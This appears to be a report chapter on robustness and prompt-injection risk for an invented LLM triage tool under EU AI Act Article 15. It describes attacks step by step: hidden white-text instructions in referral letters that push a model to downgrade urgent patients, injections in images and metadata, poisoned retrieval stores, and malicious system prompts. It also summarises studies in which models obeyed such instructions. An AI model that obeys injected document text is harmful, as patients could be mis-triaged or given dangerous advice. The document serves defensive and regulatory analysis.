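A miss rate measures how a tool performed on the inputs its provider tested. In use, two patients with similar asthma attacks may send it very different text. One may type three words and the other a page, and a doctor's letter may arrive as a clean file or a crooked scan. Robustness, in the sense of Article 15(4), means that performance stays stable under errors, faults and inconsistencies that nobody introduced deliberately.

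### Stability, accuracy and attack

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A provider has to say which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"). For the invented tool, the provider could require the exact triage level to stay the same, or only which side of the line between levels 2 and 3 it falls on, despite spelling mistakes, missing measurements or poor scans. The provider also has to decide how much deviation it will tolerate.

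A stable tool can still be inaccurate. A program that put every patient at level 3 would never change its answer, but it would miss every emergency. A tool with a good overall miss rate can also be unstable, and may give some patients a different level after somebody corrects a typo. Tamponi and colleagues therefore treat robustness testing as a second step, which compares performance under changed conditions with a baseline the provider has already measured.

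Robustness covers accidental changes to the input, whereas cybersecurity covers changes made by an attacker. Typos and scanning errors fall at random, so most are harmless. An attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, which may be an instruction to the model hidden in a document. A tool that copes well with random typos may therefore still fail on a sentence chosen by an attacker.

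### Four difficult inputs

Suppose a doctor's letter reports that a woman took 30 paracetamol tablets, 15 g in total, and the scanning software reads the total as 1.5 g. Fifteen grams can destroy an adult's liver, while 1.5 g is an ordinary amount for one day. The tablet count is still a clue to the error, because 30 tablets of 500 mg make 15 g. A robust tool would still treat the case as urgent, or at least report that the figures conflict.

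A missing vital sign is harder to handle. The triage rules that Srirag and colleagues gave their models move an adult from level 3 to level 2 if oxygen saturation is below 92%. Without the reading, the same rules give level 3. A test cannot sensibly require the same level in both cases, because the tool doesn't have the missing number. The tool should flag the missing reading and request it.

The third input is a copied note, in which a paragraph from another patient's letter ends up in the letter about the 61-year-old man with the tight chest. The paragraph reports that a recent heart scan was normal. It is fluent and medically plausible, and it makes the man look safer than he is. The only sign of the mistake may be a phrase such as "this 34-year-old woman" a few lines earlier.

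Patients who write in a second language can mislead the tool even when their sentences are correct English. A Spanish speaker may write "intoxicated" when she means something she ate poisoned her, because *intoxicado* means poisoned. A spelling check would not catch this.

### The paired test

A paired test measures the effect of ordinary variation in the input. The tester runs a case, makes one change to the input, runs it again and compares the two triage levels. Each case serves as its own control, so the difference cannot come from a different mix of patients. The tester can also see that the level changed without knowing the correct one, so the test requires less expert review than accuracy testing.

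Clinicians still have to decide how each change should affect the urgency level. Correcting a typo should not affect it, while adding a seizure should make it more urgent. AESIA's *Robustness guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of a system that detects false police reports, whose provider creates new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of the words. In a triage message, that procedure could remove the "no" from "no chest pain", and a tool would then be right to change its answer.

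The simplest measure is the change rate, the share of cases whose triage level differs between the two runs:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_{i1} \neq y_{i0}]$$

Here $y_{i0}$ is the level for the original version of case $i$, $y_{i1}$ is the level for the altered version, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Testers should count downgrades (changes to a less urgent level) separately, because they are usually more dangerous than changes to a more urgent level. A downgrade is not always an error, since the original level may have been too urgent.

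The second measure uses several equivalent versions of each urgent case and records the worst result. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if the tool misses urgent case $i$ in version $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $m$ versions of each case, the two ways of summarising the misses are:

$$\text{average miss rate} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst-case miss rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_j M_{ij}$$

The worst-case rate is the share of urgent patients whom the tool misses in at least one wording. The table shows two versions of the invented tool, each tested on ten urgent patients with ten equivalent wordings per patient.

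| | Errors on one patient | Errors spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Missed runs, of 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Patients missed at least once, of 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Average miss rate | 8% | 8% |
| Worst-case miss rate | 10% | 80% |

The two tools have the same average, but the first has trouble with one kind of patient, while the second can miss almost any patient, depending on the wording. Both would miss the same number of people if wordings occurred at random, but in practice the wording is often not random. A family practice may use the same letter template for every referral, and if that template triggers the error, it would affect every patient the practice refers.

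The worst-case rate depends on how many versions the tester tries. If each version had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 10% of patients would be missed at least once in ten versions, and about 63% in a hundred. A provider should therefore fix the set of versions before testing and report its size with the result.

### Missing, late and reordered evidence

In a study published in September 2026, Srirag and colleagues tested how six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, respond when evidence is missing or out of order. They used 425 simulated nurse–patient conversations built from real emergency records. Each model assigned a level after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and again at four later points. The researchers then deleted the opening turns, moved them to the end, shuffled the conversation or deleted later parts.

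Deleting the opening of the conversation lowered weighted kappa by between 0.03 and 0.21 at the first point. By the end of the conversation, the loss was at most 0.09 and was statistically clear for only three of the six models. Shuffling made no clear difference to any model that had received the whole conversation. The researchers conclude that the opening complaint anchors the level at every point, a conclusion that seems stronger than these figures support.

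Deleting later turns, which carried the patient's history and vital signs, changed agreement very little. This stability is a bad sign here, although a provider could present it as robustness. Kappa after the full conversation was only 0.33 to 0.46, and expert clinicians did far better on a sample of the same conversations, so the models failed to use information in the later turns. In the four open models, the probability of the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six between the first point and the last.

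The format of the evidence mattered more than its order. When the models received the cases as complete structured records, kappa was 0.59 to 0.70. Some of the gap between these results and those from the simulated conversations may come from facts that the conversations left out.

The study reports changes in kappa but not the share of cases whose level changed, which limits its use for the paired test. If as many levels move away from the correct answer as towards it, kappa can stay almost the same while many patients get a different level. The small effects of shuffling and deletion on kappa therefore don't prove that the change rate was low.

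### One added phrase

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) uses the change rate as its main outcome. The researchers took 352 children's cases from a hospital and added one phrase to each, for example about language, insurance, housing or how busy the department was. They kept the symptoms and measurements the same and instructed the models to disregard the added information unless it directly changed clinical urgency. They started with ten open models and dropped one whose answers were too unstable to compare. The table shows results across all the phrases for four of the other nine.

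| Model | Level changed | Downgrades | More urgent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned for triage | 5.3% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.8% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 41.2% | 31.9% | 9.3% |

Neither size nor medical training guaranteed stability. GPT-OSS-120B, by far the largest of the four models, and MedGemma, a medical model, both changed their answers far more often than the small Qwen model that the researchers had trained further on triage cases. GPT-OSS-120B's upward and downward changes almost cancelled out, so its average shift was less than a hundredth of a level.

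The results for language show why a paired test needs a neutral phrase for comparison. A note that the family needed an interpreter changed the urgency level assigned by the ordinary Qwen model in 25.9% of cases, mostly to a more urgent one. But a note that the language was English also changed the level in 19.0% of cases, mostly to a less urgent one, so much of the effect came from adding any phrase. After fine-tuning, these rates fell to 5.4% and 6.3%. The figures don't show how a model handles a message in imperfect English, because the cases were written in fluent English.

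Some of the added phrases could reasonably change the urgency level. A phrase saying that the child arrived by ambulance after the crew called ahead led the ordinary Qwen model to choose a more urgent level in 27.6% of cases, which might be sensible caution. But a busy shift doesn't make a child less ill, and a phrase about a busy overnight or weekend period led even the fine-tuned model to choose a less urgent level in 10.5% of cases.

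Aljohani and colleagues also checked that the fine-tuned model was not ignoring everything they added by inserting findings that should raise urgency. The model chose a more urgent level in all cases with an active seizure and in 92.6% of those with severe breathing difficulty and low oxygen. This positive control is essential because a model that ignored half of every letter would otherwise get an excellent change rate.

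The exact figures warrant caution. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT changed its level after about 72% of the demographic phrases, which is hard to reconcile with the overall table, where the two highest rates, both about 41%, belong to other models. The rates also depended heavily on the choice of cases. GPT-OSS-120B changed its level after about 53% of demographic phrases on the hospital cases, but only 26% on a set of 245 textbook-style vignettes. The fine-tuned model also did well on that set, but its training data included 245 vignettes of the same style, so it may have already seen these cases.

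The hospital cases were all paediatric, and the researchers had selected them for complete notes. The models were open, and several were small and older. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about adult triage with a current commercial model, but a provider can copy the method at low cost.

### One false detail

A scanning error can also produce a test or diagnosis that doesn't exist. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 physician-validated vignettes, each containing one fabricated detail. One example, reported in HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, was a lab test called "serum neurostatin". The researchers collected 5,400 outputs and counted how often a model elaborated on the fabricated detail as if it were real.

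The error rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. A prompt designed to reduce these errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Removing randomness from the output gave no significant improvement. Omar and colleagues describe the fabricated details as attacks, but Omar says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that false details mislead chatbots "whether those errors are intentional or accidental".

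The study did not measure triage levels, so it cannot show how often a false detail would send someone to the wrong place in the queue. A model may write confidently about an imaginary blood test and still choose level 2 because of the chest pain. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) makes a related objection to plain error rates, which count a fabricated citation and a fabricated protocol equally even though a clinician would act on them differently. For the invented tool, the more direct risk may be that the short reason it gives the nurse cites a nonexistent test, which could make a wrong level look well founded.

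The models from 2025 have newer successors, and a later study used text closer to a referral letter. According to heise's *Medical False Statements*, the study tested 20 models on material that included real discharge letters into which doctors had inserted a false recommendation. Science-Based Medicine reports that the models accepted false claims 32% of the time when the wording was neutral. This figure also measures acceptance, so a provider would still have to run its own pairs to learn the effect on triage.

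### Repeat runs of the same input

Even an unchanged input can produce different answers, because many products choose each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model always takes the most probable piece, but small differences in computation can still change the answer.

Aljohani and colleagues ran the same cases five times without random selection. Seven of the ten models gave identical levels every time, and two others did so in about 98% and 99% of cases. The tenth, MedGemma-4B-PT, was consistent in only 3.7% of cases, so the researchers dropped it. A provider needs this measurement before any paired test, because if 4% of levels change on identical input, a 5% change rate after a typo is mostly noise.

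Getting the same result from repeated runs is weak evidence of robustness. GPT-OSS-120B returned the same level in all five runs of every case, but adding one phrase changed the level in 40.8% of cases. Setting the temperature to zero means that a nurse who submits the same case twice sees the same answer, but it does not ensure the same answer when another patient describes the same symptoms in other words.

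### Handing the case to a nurse

Article 15(4) does not require a particular safeguard, but *Recital 75* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the example of a fail-safe mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies occur. In the invented tool, disagreement between runs could trigger such a mechanism and send the patient to the nurse, as an unreadable letter would.

Because identical runs reveal little, the tool should compare its answers to equivalent versions of the case, for instance with the documents in a different order or the patient's message reworded. Suppose it uses five versions and withholds its answer if the results fall on both sides of the line between levels 2 and 3. The tool missed 16 urgent patients among 1,000 cases. If its results disagreed in this way for 10 of them, those 10 would go to the nurse, and the tool itself would under-triage 6 of 200 urgent patients,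 or 3% instead of 8%. If the results also disagreed for 80 of the other 984 cases, the nurse would have to triage 90 patients without the tool's help. A provider should report the number of cases handed over alongside the lower miss rate, since any tool can look accurate if it hands over enough cases.

Referring a case to a nurse when the model's answers disagree works only for unstable errors. If the model underrates a certain asthma attack in every wording, its answers will agree and the case will not be referred. Srirag and colleagues found that the majority answer from five random runs did not beat a single run for any of their six models on the full simulated conversations. Adding a second model may not help much either, because the six models agreed with one another more than with the correct level. The researchers tested voting but not referral, so disagreement could still be a useful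 warning even though the majority is often wrong. The provider would have to measure how many of its tool's misses the referral rule catches.

Missing information is a simpler trigger, because software can check for it before the model runs. AESIA describes a staff promotion system that lists employees with less data than average so that somebody can complete their records. The same check would work for a missing oxygen reading. AESIA also suggests estimating missing values from people with complete data, but this would be dangerous in triage. Most patients have normal oxygen levels, so the estimate would usually be normal even for a patient who is short of oxygen.

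Staff also need to know when a fallback has been triggered. AESIA recommends alerting the people responsible and shutting the system down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. In an emergency department, a shutdown that nobody notices leaves patients waiting, and a case without an urgency level could drop to the bottom of a list sorted by urgency. The software should place such a case at the top until a nurse has seen the patient.

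## Prompt injection through incoming documents

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in a document instead of typing it into the tool directly. A tool that reads referral letters is exposed to anyone who can write or alter one. Software can recognise a missing oxygen reading or an illegible scan and hand the case to a nurse, but these checks may not catch a letter that contains an extra sentence written for the model, because the letter may look complete and legible.

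### From the letter to the triage level

A referral letter usually reaches the invented tool as a PDF. The file stores characters along with details such as their position, font, size and colour. A viewer uses these details to draw the page, but extraction software usually discards them and collects the characters into one string of plain text.

The tool then assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the protocol, the patient's message, the text of the letter and a request for a triage level. Srirag and colleagues published a prompt with a similar layout. Its first part contains the triage rules and gives the model the role of an experienced triage nurse. Its second part contains the heading "Patient record", the record and a request for a level from 1 to 5 in a fixed format. Only a heading and some line breaks separate the record from the request. This was harmless in the study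 because the researchers supplied the records, but in a hospital outsiders would write part of the record.

The model follows such headings only because it was trained to, so no firm boundary separates data from instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which a visitor types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks there may never be one.

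An intruder who gets into the outside practice's computer could alter the letter about the 61-year-old man with the tight chest, leaving the diabetes and the narrowed coronary artery in place but adding, in white type, an instruction for any software to rate the case as routine. The extraction software would pick up the added words with the rest. The model's input would then contain both a protocol that puts chest pain with known heart disease at level 2 and an instruction that contradicts it. The attack fails if the model follows the protocol. Otherwise, the model follows the instruction and downgrades the case from level 2, the rating the unaltered letter led to, to level 4, perhaps with the reason that the man has stable heart disease and needs a routine review.

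The nurse is unlikely to spot the cause, because the letter looks the same on screen as it did when the doctor signed it, and the tool's reason mentions a heart condition the man really has. The nurse could still overrule the tool after seeing how ill he looks.

### What a person sees and what the model receives

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) is a benchmark built around this gap between the page and the extracted text. It contains 29,322 PDFs based on 4,983 computer-generated one-page documents, such as memos, forms, invoices and course handouts. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction, for example in white, tiny or invisible text, or in text placed beyond the edge of the page. The other 19,548 are harmless originals or controls derived from the same documents. Automatic checks had to find the instruction in the raw text of each altered file but not in its clean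 version. They also inspected an image of the page to confirm that the instruction was hidden.

The researchers then tested whether software could detect the altered files. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that looks for injection in plain text, found only 25.2% of them. Their own detector, which combined the text with information about how the file draws it, found 971 of the 973 altered files in the test and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. Judging by the accuracy reported for matched pairs, all 78 were controls, about 8% of those tested.

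Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that extracting only the text from a document destroys evidence of an attack. A sentence about how to rate a patient may look unremarkable as plain text, but it is very suspicious if it is white on a white page. Their results only partly support this argument. Two models that used only information about how the text was drawn on the page did poorly, with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.65. (F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) A model that used only the text got a perfect score, but it relied partly on marker phrases that the researchers had put around the hidden instructions. They removed those markers from their own detector's input but reported no text-only model trained on the cleaned text, so it is unclear how much the drawing information added.

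The benchmark also contains no clinical letters or scans. One hiding technique was an acrostic, which spells out a message through initial letters. When the researchers left this technique out of the training data, the detector ranked the altered file above its control in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. They did not test whether any language model followed the hidden text, so the benchmark shows that invisible text reaches the model's input, but not how often it changes the output.

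### Other routes into the input

An attacker doesn't have to hide the text. A busy nurse may not read an instruction in ordinary black type on page seven of a long letter, but the software extracts every page.

Scanned letters and photographs can also carry injected instructions, because the tool either converts the words in the image to text or passes the image to a model that can read them. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite work by Clusmann and colleagues in which malicious instructions in text or images made models significantly less accurate at detecting malignant lesions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists other places to hide instructions, including characters with no visible width, encoded characters, blank space and file metadata such as the title and author.

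Hospital records also have free-text fields, such as those for allergies or an earlier doctor's remarks. Goh and colleagues warn that imported clinical notes could carry instructions into software connected to the record. Once an instruction is in the record, the software may read it again at every later visit, long after the attacker has lost access.

### Poisoned guidelines and stored cases

Retrieval gives an attacker the widest reach. Somebody who altered the hypothetical tool's stored chest-pain protocol could affect every patient with chest pain without changing any incoming letter. The alteration could just change the rule, so it would not need to mention software or look like a command to a model.

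*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this kind of covert misinformation. The target systems answer questions about a medical image by retrieving similar images and their reports from a store. The researchers added 40 poisoned entries, less than 1% of the store, and imperceptibly altered the images so that the search would select them for many different queries, which the researchers did not need to know in advance.

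The researchers expected models to reject or correct obvious medical errors, so they altered the reports only where doctors might reasonably disagree. Some changes made a finding sound less severe, and others recommended a later follow-up. With GPT-4o and one search method, accuracy on yes/no questions about one collection of chest X-rays was 77.9% with the poisoned store, compared with an average of 89.6% with a clean one. On a second collection, accuracy was only about one percentage point lower with poisoning (36.8% against 37.8%), but it was poor even without it.

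The image technique would not work on the invented tool, which retrieves written protocols from a store that hospital staff maintain. An attacker would first need access to that store, but could then still use plausible content, since a protocol that moved chest pain with known heart disease from level 2 to level 3 could pass for an ordinary revision. A tool that also retrieved similar past cases, as Wong and Wong's system does, could be easier to poison if the stored cases included patients' messages and outside letters. One altered letter could then affect other patients months later.

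### Hard cases

A referral letter is supposed to affect the triage level, so a definition of injection has to separate attacks from the letter's ordinary influence.

A doctor's letter that ends with "please see urgently" isn't prompt injection, even though the phrase is grammatically an instruction and may lead the tool to choose a more urgent level. The doctor is writing to hospital staff, and the request is evidence that a clinician who knows the patient is worried. A useful check is whether the sentence would still have a purpose if only people read the letter. An instruction about how software should rate the case would fail this check. If the tool put every patient whose letter said "please see urgently" at level 1, that would be an accuracy problem for the provider rather than an attack.

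A false laboratory value without a command is also not injection. If somebody replaced the man's high result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, with a normal one, he could be sent to the waiting room, but the false result would mislead a nurse in the same way. It would exploit trust in the document's source, whereas injection exploits the missing boundary between data and instructions. Omar and colleagues' experiment with fabricated details showed that models are vulnerable to falsehoods too.

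Fabricated guidelines are harder to classify, because the tool is supposed to follow guidelines. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, an experiment in which most attacks succeeded, counts counterfeit meta-analyses and fabricated guidelines as prompt injection. That seems right for a false guideline pasted into a referral letter, because the model follows it as if it were a hospital rule, which a letter has no authority to set. A false protocol in the hospital's own document store is poisoning, and it is also injection if it changes a rule that the model then follows. The reports in Yang and colleagues' experiment were poisoning alone, because they only misstated facts.

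A patient who rates her pain as ten out of ten when it is closer to six is exaggerating. Nurses have always had to deal with this, and they can look at the patient to judge for themselves. If she added a line telling the software to choose level 1, that would be direct injection, even if her pain really were ten out of ten.

Instructions can also get into a letter by accident. A doctor may draft the letter with a chatbot and paste in part of the prompt, such as an instruction to keep the text short and leave out old diagnoses. The triage model might follow that instruction and leave the patient's heart disease out of its assessment. Goh and colleagues define prompt injection as an attacker's act, which would exclude this case. David C's definition includes it, because it describes how developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and doesn't require an attacker. The provider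 will probably want to fix accidental and deliberate cases together, but it makes sense to classify the accidental ones under robustness, because Article 15 divides failures by cause.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which a user tries to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a request for unsafe medical advice as fiction. The distinction matters in triage because training a model to refuse dangerous requests would not obviously make it refuse an injected instruction to answer "level 4", which is an ordinary answer.

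Data poisoning, as the Act uses the term, happens earlier, when someone corrupts the model's training data. Goh and colleagues cite a study by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text. Poisoning affects every hospital that uses the model, whereas an injected instruction works only while it is in the input.

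### Whether Article 15(5) covers injection

As worded, Article 15(5) covers prompt injection through a document if an unauthorised third party is attempting to alter the output by exploiting a system vulnerability.

The intruder who altered the man's letter to get a different triage level was clearly attempting to alter the output. But the doctor who wrote "please see urgently" also hoped to influence the output, so requiring an attempt excludes little except accidents. An instruction that somebody pasted in by mistake is not an attempt to alter the output, and it falls more naturally under Article 15(4), which covers errors and inconsistencies.

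The intruder is also plainly unauthorised. Patients and referring doctors are harder to classify because the hospital invites them to send text. It may seem odd to call them unauthorised because of what a letter contains when they are authorised to send it.

Authorisation is limited in scope. The hospital authorises the doctor to supply clinical information, but not to set the rules by which the tool rates patients. David C compares injection to the "confused deputy" problem in computer security, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act on their behalf. That person may still be entitled to use the program for other things.

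The list of attacks in Article 15(5) supports this reading. It includes inputs designed to make the model err, which often come from people with general permission to submit inputs. If that permission made them authorised, the paragraph would not cover many of the attacks it lists.

The Act does not define "unauthorised third party". Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties", which describes an intruder better than a frightened patient who wants to be seen sooner. A patient who types into the tool is also arguably a user rather than a third party, and a hospital employee who alters the protocol is harder still to describe as one. Even if the term is read narrowly, the provider would have to consider these people under the general duty in Article 15(1) and the risk management rules in Article 9, which cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

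The remaining condition is that the attack exploits a system vulnerability. Security specialists use "vulnerability" for weaknesses of design as well as programming errors, and David C calls prompt injection a class of application vulnerability. The condition can therefore be met even if a provider argues that the model is working as designed when it reads and responds to text, and that there is no bug to repair. The condition also excludes ordinary false information, such as a forged troponin result. The forgery may literally be an input designed to cause a mistake, but it would deceive a nurse just as well, so it does not exploit the "AI specific vulnerabilities" that the Act's list concerns.

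Injection doesn't have to match an item on that list exactly, because the list is introduced by the words "shall include, where appropriate" and so does not limit the general duty in the first sentence of Article 15(5). *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which maps the Act's requirements to types of risk, derives adversarial input, model poisoning and exploitation of model flaws from the list. Injection could count as adversarial input or as exploitation of a model flaw. The tool's purpose is to judge urgency, so rating a possible heart attack as routine is a serious mistake even if the model was following an instruction.

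*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise considers Article 15 broad enough to cover many forms of manipulation, but finds its list poorly suited to AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. This criticism hardly applies to the invented tool, which returns one level and takes no further action. The definitions of prompt injection in prEN 18282, the draft standard for Article 15(5), also suggest that the Article covers such attacks.

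The table applies this reading to the hard cases.

| Text in the input | Prompt injection? | Most likely provision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction from an intruder | Yes | Article 15(5) |
| Patient's instruction to the software | Yes, direct | Article 15(5), if authorisation has a scope |
| False guideline in a referral letter | Yes | Article 15(5), with the same condition if the sender wrote it |
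| Protocol rule altered by a hospital employee | Yes | Articles 15(1) and 9; Article 15(5) is doubtful |
| Instruction pasted in by accident | Same mechanism, no attack | Article 15(4) |
| Forged laboratory value | No | Article 9; Article 15(5) is doubtful |
| Exaggerated symptoms or "please see urgently" | No | Article 15(1), as a matter of accuracy |

The argument that Article 15(5) covers prompt injection through incoming documents is strong, but no court has tested it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and notes that earlier researchers had given them little attention. Even if Article 15(5) applies, the tool would not have to withstand every injection, because the article requires technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances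 and the risks.

### Motives and known incidents

David C's example of indirect injection is a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's software approves it for an interview. A patient who wants to be seen sooner, or a practice that wants the hospital to see its patients quickly, has a similar motive. Either would aim for a higher urgency level, which can still harm other patients by moving them back in the queue.

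A downgrade helps someone who wants to hurt a particular patient, disrupt the hospital or extort money from it. Such attackers are presumably rarer but may be more persistent.

Data thieves would gain little from the invented tool, because it returns only a level and a short reason. They have more to gain from agents that can search records or send messages. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract personal information just by sending an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. Armitage, a GP, worries that an attack on an agent in general practice could expose the practice's entire database.

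Some people hide instructions in documents for legitimate reasons. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* places them in the PDFs of scientific manuscripts so that any review written by a language model will contain an identifying watermark. A doctor who suspects that nobody at the hospital reads his letters any more might hide an instruction in one to show that software is processing them. The instruction could affect the triage level even if that was his only aim.

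As of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of injected text changing a real patient's care. Some reports can give a different impression. The OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026) classifies research on medical chatbots as an "AI Incident" because experimental attacks succeeded at high rates, but it describes no harm to a patient. The page marks its explanation for the classification as AI-generated.

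HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) comes closer, because it concerns a product in clinical use. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, says its researchers took two hours in autumn 2025 to find a way into an AI scribe that documented visits by more than two million patients a week. Instructions hidden in an imported record, such as a referral letter, could take over the model. An attacker could then use a flaw in the scribe's PDF-generation service to obtain passwords and two weeks of consultation transcripts. The scribe's maker claimed compliance with several security and privacy standards, but HiddenLayer says none of them requires protection against prompt injection. Despite its title, the account reports no attack by outsiders, and it is hard to verify because it doesn't name the product.

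A real error in a patient's record shows how difficult an injection might be to recognise. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that a London patient was invited to diabetic screening because an AI-generated record falsely listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summaries, from Anima Health's tool Annie, also included an invented hospital address. NHS officials described the incident as a one-off human error, and the article does not mention injection.

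An injected falsehood could look much like an ordinary model error, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. If staff found a heart attack patient assigned to triage level 4, they would probably blame the model. They could trace the error to hidden text only if somebody had kept the original file and the exact text the model received.

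## What experiments on medical language models have found

Hospitals have documented no cases of injected text changing medical output, so the evidence on how often this happens comes from experiments. Each of the four described here put the attacker's text in a different place: an image, the tool's hidden instructions, the user's message or a retrieved document. None tested a tool that assigns triage levels from letters.

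### Attack success and serious harm

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, so it depends heavily on how the tester defines success. Suppose a tester adds an instruction to the letters of 100 level 2 patients, and the invented tool moves 30 of the patients to level 3 and 10 to level 4. If any downgrade counts as success, the rate is 40%. If an odd phrase in the tool's reason also counts, the rate could be higher, although the phrase wouldn't make any patient wait longer.

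The clinical harm event rate includes only attempts whose output a judge considers severe enough to seriously harm a patient. If only a move to level 4 qualifies, the rate in this example is 10%.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, a benchmark for medical prompt injection, calculate both rates from one severity scale, which runs from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). Level 2 on that scale is a moderate error that could mislead, and level 3 is a serious error that could cause harm. With $n$ attacks, and $s_i$ as the severity of the answer to attack $i$:

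$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \geq 2], \qquad \text{clinical harm event rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \geq 3]$$

Under these definitions, an attack can count as successful even if the model ignored the injected instruction and made a harmful mistake of its own. A model that followed the instruction without doing harm would not add to either rate.

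### Instructions in images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, by Clusmann and colleagues, used images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and stained tissue. The researchers asked four models from 2024 to describe each image, with and without an instruction to report the organ as healthy. They placed the instruction in the prompt text, in the image itself or in an earlier image in the same conversation. A physician checked whether each answer missed the lesion.

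Because the models missed some lesions even without an attack, the researchers defined the attack success rate as the increase in the share of missed lesions.

| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

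The increase was statistically significant for every model. The total in the abstract is 594 attacks, but the numbers given for each model add up to 509. All the attacks are variations on 18 images, a small sample of patients.

Very faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was much less effective against the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions when the instruction was easy to see and 14% when it was faint, perhaps because the model could not read the faint text. An attacker can hide white text in a PDF letter without making it harder for the model to read, because the model receives the words without their colour.

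Clusmann and colleagues also tried some simple defences. Adding a sentence about ethical standards to the prompt reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not significantly help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer did not help those three either.

The scoring was fairly lenient. If a model reported no abnormalities but mentioned that it had ignored them as instructed, the researchers counted the answer as harmless, presumably because the remark would alert a reader. The invented tool could include such a warning only in the short reason it gives with its triage level.

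### Instructions in the tool's own prompt

An attacker who controls a medical tool's software can put a malicious instruction in its hidden prompt. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 200 discharge notes of intensive care patients, which GPT-4 had shortened. The models had to advise on COVID-19 vaccination, list drugs and choose diagnostic tests. The malicious instructions told them to advise against the vaccine, include a dangerous drug combination or order unnecessary scans. The table shows the share of notes for which four of the models gave each recommendation, before and after the attack.

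| Model | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% → 4.0% | 0.5% → 80.6% | 24.9% → 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% → 6.5% | 1.0% → 61.2% | 29.9% → 93.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% → 2.5% | 3.0% → 86.0% | 36.0% → 95.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36.0% → 11.9% | 2.5% → 11.4% | 6.5% → 16.9% |

PMC-Llama, a medical model, changed its drug and test recommendations least under attack, but the researchers attribute this to its poor understanding of instructions. A triage model that resisted attacks for the same reason would probably also fail to follow the hospital's protocol.

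The results without an attack also varied widely. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8.0% of notes under the normal prompt, so its low rate after the attack (0.5%) is weak evidence of the attack's effect.

The attack's success also depended on the kind of patient. The vaccine instruction referred to complications of the patient's current condition, which suited patients in intensive care. It had limited success with GPT-4 on published case reports, many of which described patients who had finished treatment. An attacker who knew the patient could adapt the instruction, so testing with a fixed set of attacks may underestimate the risk.

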